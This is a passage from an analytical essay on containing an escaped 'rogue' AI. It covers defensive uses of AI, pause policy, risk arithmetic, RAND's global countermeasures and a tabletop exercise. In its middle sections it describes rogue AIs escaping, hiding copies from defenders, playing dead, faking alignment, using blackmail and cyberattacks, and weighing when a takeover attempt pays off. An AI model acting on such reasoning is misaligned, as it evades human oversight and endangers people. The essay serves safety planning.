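Carlsmith makes the broader case for this kind of work in an essay on "AI for AI safety". He argues that AI labour could become so plentiful that it would be foolish to spend it on making AI more capable and not on making the world safer. Most of the defensive jobs he suggests don't require an AI to attack anything. They differ mainly in who has to agree:

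| Job for the defenders' AI | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in software, or proving mathematically that code is secure | Whoever maintains the software, then whoever installs the update |
| Looking for signs of a rogue on a network | The network's owner, within privacy law |
| Detecting attempts to manipulate people | The people who choose to use the tool |
| Designing rapid tests, vaccines and germ-killing lamps | Nobody for most of the design work; regulators and buyers before use |
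| Competing for work that a rogue could earn money from | Customers |
| Shutting down dangerous projects by hacking them | A government with the legal power to order it |

Only the last job closely resembles the router example. Carlsmith doubts that competing for a rogue's income is the best use of effort, and the other jobs still face the delays described in earlier sections. For example, a water company can refuse to install a patch whether a person or an AI wrote it. But these delays come from needing ordinary permission from the people affected, which is easier to get than permission for an AI to break into strangers' machines.

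Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. People may fail to get an AI's best work out of it, or fail to recognise bad work. A misaligned AI might do good work on other tasks but sabotage safety research. And an AI capable enough to transform the world's defences might be capable enough to escape and take over. Sabotage is the most worrying of these for a cap, because it would combine with the common-cause problem. The defenders would be asking AIs closely related to the rogue to design protection against it.

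### When can defenders pause and still gain ground?

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve the world's defences but can't yet disempower humanity. If developers can manage only a limited pause, he suggests that this may be a good time for it, because existing AI can make good use of the extra months. He isn't sure the sweet spot exists or would last long. He also admits people have reason to distrust developers who keep moving quickly towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

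A pause in AI development is compatible with capping the rogue if the pause also stops the rogue from improving. Governments therefore have to limit large training runs for everyone, including companies that might secretly train a model for the rogue, and they have to act before the rogue acquires a large computing cluster. If only the companies that obey them pause, the rogue or its partners could use the time to catch up.

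The rogue AI must also be unable to take newer models. A complete pause would make this easier, because no frontier developer would be producing any. But companies may already have unreleased models better than the one that escaped, and developers elsewhere may keep publishing open-weight models. A pause in training therefore has to come with strict protection for stored weights and some limit on what developers publish.

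Finally, defenders have to keep using the AI they already have. The 2026 pauses are encouraging in this respect. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to secure systems first, so that work could restart before other research, and Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety, so outside inspectors would need to check that the company doesn't use the exemption to avoid the wait for other work.

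A rushed pause could also stop defensive work. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with access to the internet. That was a reasonable way to contain agents that had just broken out, but a defensive AI needs those same abilities to test patches and trace intruders. If every company did this everywhere after an escape, the rogue would be free to act while the defenders' AI could not do this work. Defenders should decide beforehand which models may keep working, on which machines and under whose supervision.

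## Does time favour the defenders, or should they try to remove the rogue?

A cap has to last as long as the rogue does, so even a small yearly risk of catastrophe can add up. But if defences improve quickly enough, most of the risk comes in the first few years and the total stays small however long the rogue survives. The rate of improvement therefore affects how much harm defenders should be willing to cause to remove the rogue.

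### How does the risk add up?

Let *h*(*t*) be the yearly rate at which a rogue AI causes a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, at time *t* after its escape. The chance of at least one catastrophe over a given period is

1 − exp(−∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The integral adds up the rate over the period, and the exponential gives the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe. In the following invented cases, the rate always starts at 2% a year:

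| What happens to the yearly rate | Risk in the first year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 2.0% | 18% | 63% |
| Halves every three years | 1.8% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Halves every year | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Falls almost as fast at first, but levels off at 0.2% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 12% |

If the rate stays at 2% a year, the total risk after ten years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. If the rate starts at 2% and halves every year, its integral over all future time is 0.02/ln 2, or about 0.029, so the total risk never reaches 3%. Half of that risk comes in the first year.

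The last row may be the most realistic, because some old industrial equipment will stay unpatched and some people will always be open to persuasion. Even a floor of 0.2% a year makes the total over 50 years four times as high as it would be if the rate kept halving.

The defence that improves most slowly matters most. Suppose that cyberattacks and biological weapons each add 1% a year to the risk at the start. If the cyber risk halves every year but the biological risk takes ten years to halve, the total risk over all time is about 15%, and more than nine-tenths of it is biological.

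### Would a rogue that is falling behind strike early?

In the formula, catastrophes happen at random, like accidents. But a rogue AI can choose when to act, and it may act soon if it knows it is falling behind.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argued to the philosopher Toby Ord that a misaligned AI may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning, perhaps as little as one in 10,000. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model with strange goals can expect a more powerful one with different goals to take its place. Ord agreed, and pointed out that the older worry, that a misaligned AI would wait until it was certain to win, had assumed it could wait a long time and still be the same AI. Barten and Martin mistakenly attribute Wiblin's remark to Ord.

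Barten and Martin suggest that an AI might also strike early because it is overconfident or wants something much smaller than world domination. They expect such an AI to use blackmail and cyberattacks on power, finance and communications to cause enough chaos for it to survive and gather resources.

Wiblin was talking about models that their developers will soon retire. A rogue AI has already avoided retirement, because its copies keep running whatever its developer releases next. Its position still weakens as defences improve, but how much time it has depends on the defence. *The polarity problem*, a paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, models such contests using how long an attack and a defence each take to develop and how far the defender lags behind. If a rogue escapes when it is level with the defenders, its attack has to be ready before the defence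 is. Suppose an attack takes three months to prepare. If the defence is new ventilation that takes three years to install, the rogue can wait 33 months before it starts. If the defence is a patch that reaches most machines in 43 days, the attack won't be ready in time.

Whether a rogue should attempt an unlikely takeover also depends on what it wants. Suppose an attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and failure would expose the rogue and cut its expected survival from ten years to one. It should then make the attempt only if it values success more than about 9,000 years of hiding. Ord noted that takeover appeals to an AI with unlimited goals because it could then do what it wanted for thousands of years, perhaps across the galaxy. A rogue that merely wants to keep running has little reason to make the attempt.

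A rogue might also care mainly about survival if it thought designing a successor was too risky. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that flees its developer for this reason. To ensure that a successor shared its goals, the model would have to solve the alignment problem in secret. It would therefore cap its own capability, at least until it found a solution.

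Waiting could improve a rogue's chances. Defenders may relax or cut their budgets, and someone may publish a better model for it to switch to. Segerie suggests that rogue AIs could learn to play dead to avoid elimination, as happened in a simulation of evolution.

A rogue might also offer to stop its attacks and reveal the software flaws it had found, in return for permission to run on a few servers. The offer would be most valuable early on, before defenders found the same flaws themselves. But defenders would have no good way to check whether it had kept other copies, and a deal might encourage other AIs to escape.

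Some evidence suggests that an AI is less likely to cause harm if it has a peaceful option. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that models generally preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals, but were willing to take harmful actions when the researchers closed off the ethical ones. None of these models had escaped, so a rogue may behave differently. Still, a hunt that left a rogue no peaceful way to survive could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

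A rogue that struck early and failed would at least give people a warning. Wiblin thought this would really change attitudes. Ord was less sure, because people might find a feeble attempt endearing, like a toddler's attempt to deceive them. If the defences worked perfectly, people might also conclude that they always would.

### Can a rogue hide and grow at the same time?

A rogue that waits for a better chance has to avoid being found. Alexey Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that this conflicts with almost everything else it might want to do. To take over, a rogue has to hide, improve itself and gather resources such as money, allies and compute. A large training run would make it easier to notice, and so would gathering resources, which would also distract it from improving. If it doesn't improve, it has no advantage over other AIs. It could do these things in turn, but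 that takes time, and its competitors don't have to wait.

A commenter objected that large training runs aren't hard to keep secret, since nobody outside companies such as Thinking Machines knows the details of their runs. Turchin replied that datacentre operators presumably know who their customers are. The cap relies on the same assumption, which fails if a customer is secretly working for the rogue. Turchin was more worried about an AI that pretended to be aligned and allied with the owner of a large AI company, because it could do all its training openly.

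Running a model is easier to hide than training one, but each extra copy makes hiding harder. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance each month of finding any particular copy. With ten copies, there is a 90% chance that all of them will go unnoticed for a month. With 300, the chance is 5%, and each discovery may provide clues to the others.

If a capped rogue has given up on training a successor, it needs fewer chips and less money, so it has less reason to do anything that would reveal it. A cap could therefore make the rogue less harmful but harder to detect and remove.

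### Is a surviving rogue a nuisance or a growing danger?

Segerie's main fear in the 2024 exchange was that a self-copying AI would become permanent, like "an endemic virus that is hard to shut down". Even if every cloud company restarted its machines, the AI could hibernate on someone's home computer, or a person could download the weights and launch it again, and it could then spread everywhere else from that one place.

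Richard Ngo treats such a rogue as a nuisance, replying that some deaths would be a very small harm compared with the benefits of AI. The benefits would still be greater if the losses were large. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's warning that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars of damage. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even a small boost from AI would be worth more than the damage.

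Segerie accepted a good deal of this. He thought that the first self-copying AIs would probably do more good than harm, and that early ones might be stupid enough that people could stop them. He disagreed with Ngo mostly about what would happen later. Once people couldn't remove an AI, Segerie expected something like natural selection. The copies that were best at surviving and gaining resources would become more common, and their goals would change too, until they pushed towards a full takeover.

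Ngo and Segerie were both mainly concerned with whether defenders could prevent a takeover. Ngo expected that they would, while Segerie thought that failing to remove the rogue would eventually lead to one. Neither focused mainly on mass casualties, although a capped rogue is more likely to cause those than to take over.

A comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, supports Ngo's side. The commenter argues that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of humans and other AIs to gain control of the world. They consider this extremely unlikely, because specialists will be better than any single AI at most things. Gaining control would be even harder for a capped rogue, since its competitors keep improving.

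A cap doesn't stop natural selection among the rogue's copies. Copies with the same weights can still differ in their notes, software and caution. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and 100 of them are unusually careful. Each month, defenders delete half of the ordinary copies but only a tenth of the careful ones, and the rogue makes no new ones. After a year, about 30 copies remain, and all but two or three are careful. These survivors are the hardest to find, and any new copies will probably inherit their habits. Such selection favours hiding more than power, so it makes removal harder without necessarily bringing takeover closer.

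Ngo's comparison with the benefits of AI also can't show whether defenders should remove a rogue. People get those benefits from models that work for them, and would still get them if the rogue disappeared. To decide, defenders have to compare the harm the rogue does with the harm of removing it.

### What would removal involve?

Much of the work of removing a rogue AI would be routine. Cloud companies can close suspicious accounts, and internet providers can help customers clean infected devices, as they did with the Mirai botnet. These measures are cheap and reduce the number of copies, but they are unlikely to find all of them.

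Vermeer (2025) looks at much more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The paper considers only measures with global reach that the US might take alone and at short notice, which excludes local steps such as cutting the power to a datacentre.

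The US could explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large datacentres may be well shielded too. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

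Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. The explosions might destroy the power grids and computers that people needed to fight the rogue. The rogue could then restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this is a viable option.

One way to shut down the internet is to disable the system that networks use to tell each other where to send data. This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the US. Another way is to attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. That looks easier, because 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies stored on other computers expired. But a rogue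 could use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites and private links.

None of these methods would delete any copies of the rogue. They would slow its spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but people would then have to hunt the copies down without the internet. Losing the internet would also do enormous damage, since banks, emergency services and industrial equipment all depend on it. In 2024, one faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to ABC News, even though most of the internet was still working.

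Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could spread from machine to machine as the rogue does. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power so that the rogue couldn't use it. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue's copies and delete them. These seem more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage, but nobody has built them for this purpose.

Vermeer's main doubt is whether a hunter can be both effective and under control. It may lose to an unrestricted rogue if its owners restrict it, and may become a second rogue if they don't. But a hunter could have whole datacentres to itself while the rogue scrounged for machines, which might make up for the restrictions. A cap would help preserve that advantage. Digital vermin are less attractive against a capped rogue, because they would take over the hospital and office computers that defenders wanted to protect.

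Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, and that countries should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. All of these measures are meant for an AI that threatens human survival or the US government. Against a rogue capped at late-2026 capabilities, an electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown would almost certainly do more harm than the rogue.

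### Would defenders know whom they were fighting?

A government can't decide whether to remove a rogue until it knows that there is one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency". About 50 people, including current and former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

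Before the players knew this, they wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the spread |

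The players saw these responses as incompatible. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help search the world's networks. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive action, so the temptation to act might have been strongest when they had the least information. A rogue AI could make this worse by planting false evidence against another country.

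They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating datacentres the attacker might have entered. They also wanted to shut down particular machines at risk, but thought the US government had little ability to do this.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the story. Smith and colleagues wrote that spread into the story, so it is little evidence of how far a real rogue would spread. The players' disagreement over whom to blame is more informative, because it came from their own judgements, and some of them had held the jobs they were playing.

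### When is removal worth attempting?

Removal is worth attempting when the harm it averts exceeds the harm it causes. Let *H* be the harm a capped rogue can be expected to do from now on, *q* the fraction of that harm an attempt would prevent on average, and *C* the harm the attempt would cause. Defenders should go ahead if

*q* × *H* > *C*.

*C* includes any attack that the attempt provokes, and the damage done if defenders blame the wrong country or disable the wrong machines.

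To see how the rule works, suppose the only harm is a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. If the yearly risk starts at 2% and halves every year, the expected number of deaths is about 280,000. If the risk stays at 2% for ten years, the number is 1.8 million. Now suppose that shutting down the internet would kill 50,000 people and prevent a tenth of the expected deaths. The shutdown would save 28,000 people in the first case, fewer than it would kill, but 180,000 in the second, which would make it worth doing.

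Waiting weakens the argument for drastic action if defences are improving quickly. After a year in the first case, half the risk has passed, so the same shutdown would save only 14,000 people. Drastic action would have to come early to do much good, but early on, defenders are least likely to know what they are fighting. Less harmful measures avoid this problem. Closing a rogue's cloud accounts would be worthwhile even if it prevented only 1% of the expected deaths, as long as it didn't provoke an attack.

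Removal also competes with protection. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, arguing that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every threat may require one power to watch everybody, and a powerful AI could take over the tools built for this and use them to attack. One commenter wondered why people would build protective defences in time, since even Covid hadn't led to massive investment in them. If they don't, the yearly risk falls more slowly and removal becomes more attractive.

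A cap can therefore be the best choice available and still be dangerous. If the risk stayed at 2% a year and every way of removing the rogue would kill more people than it saved, defenders would be right to leave it capped, but they would still face an 18% chance of losing ten million people within ten years.
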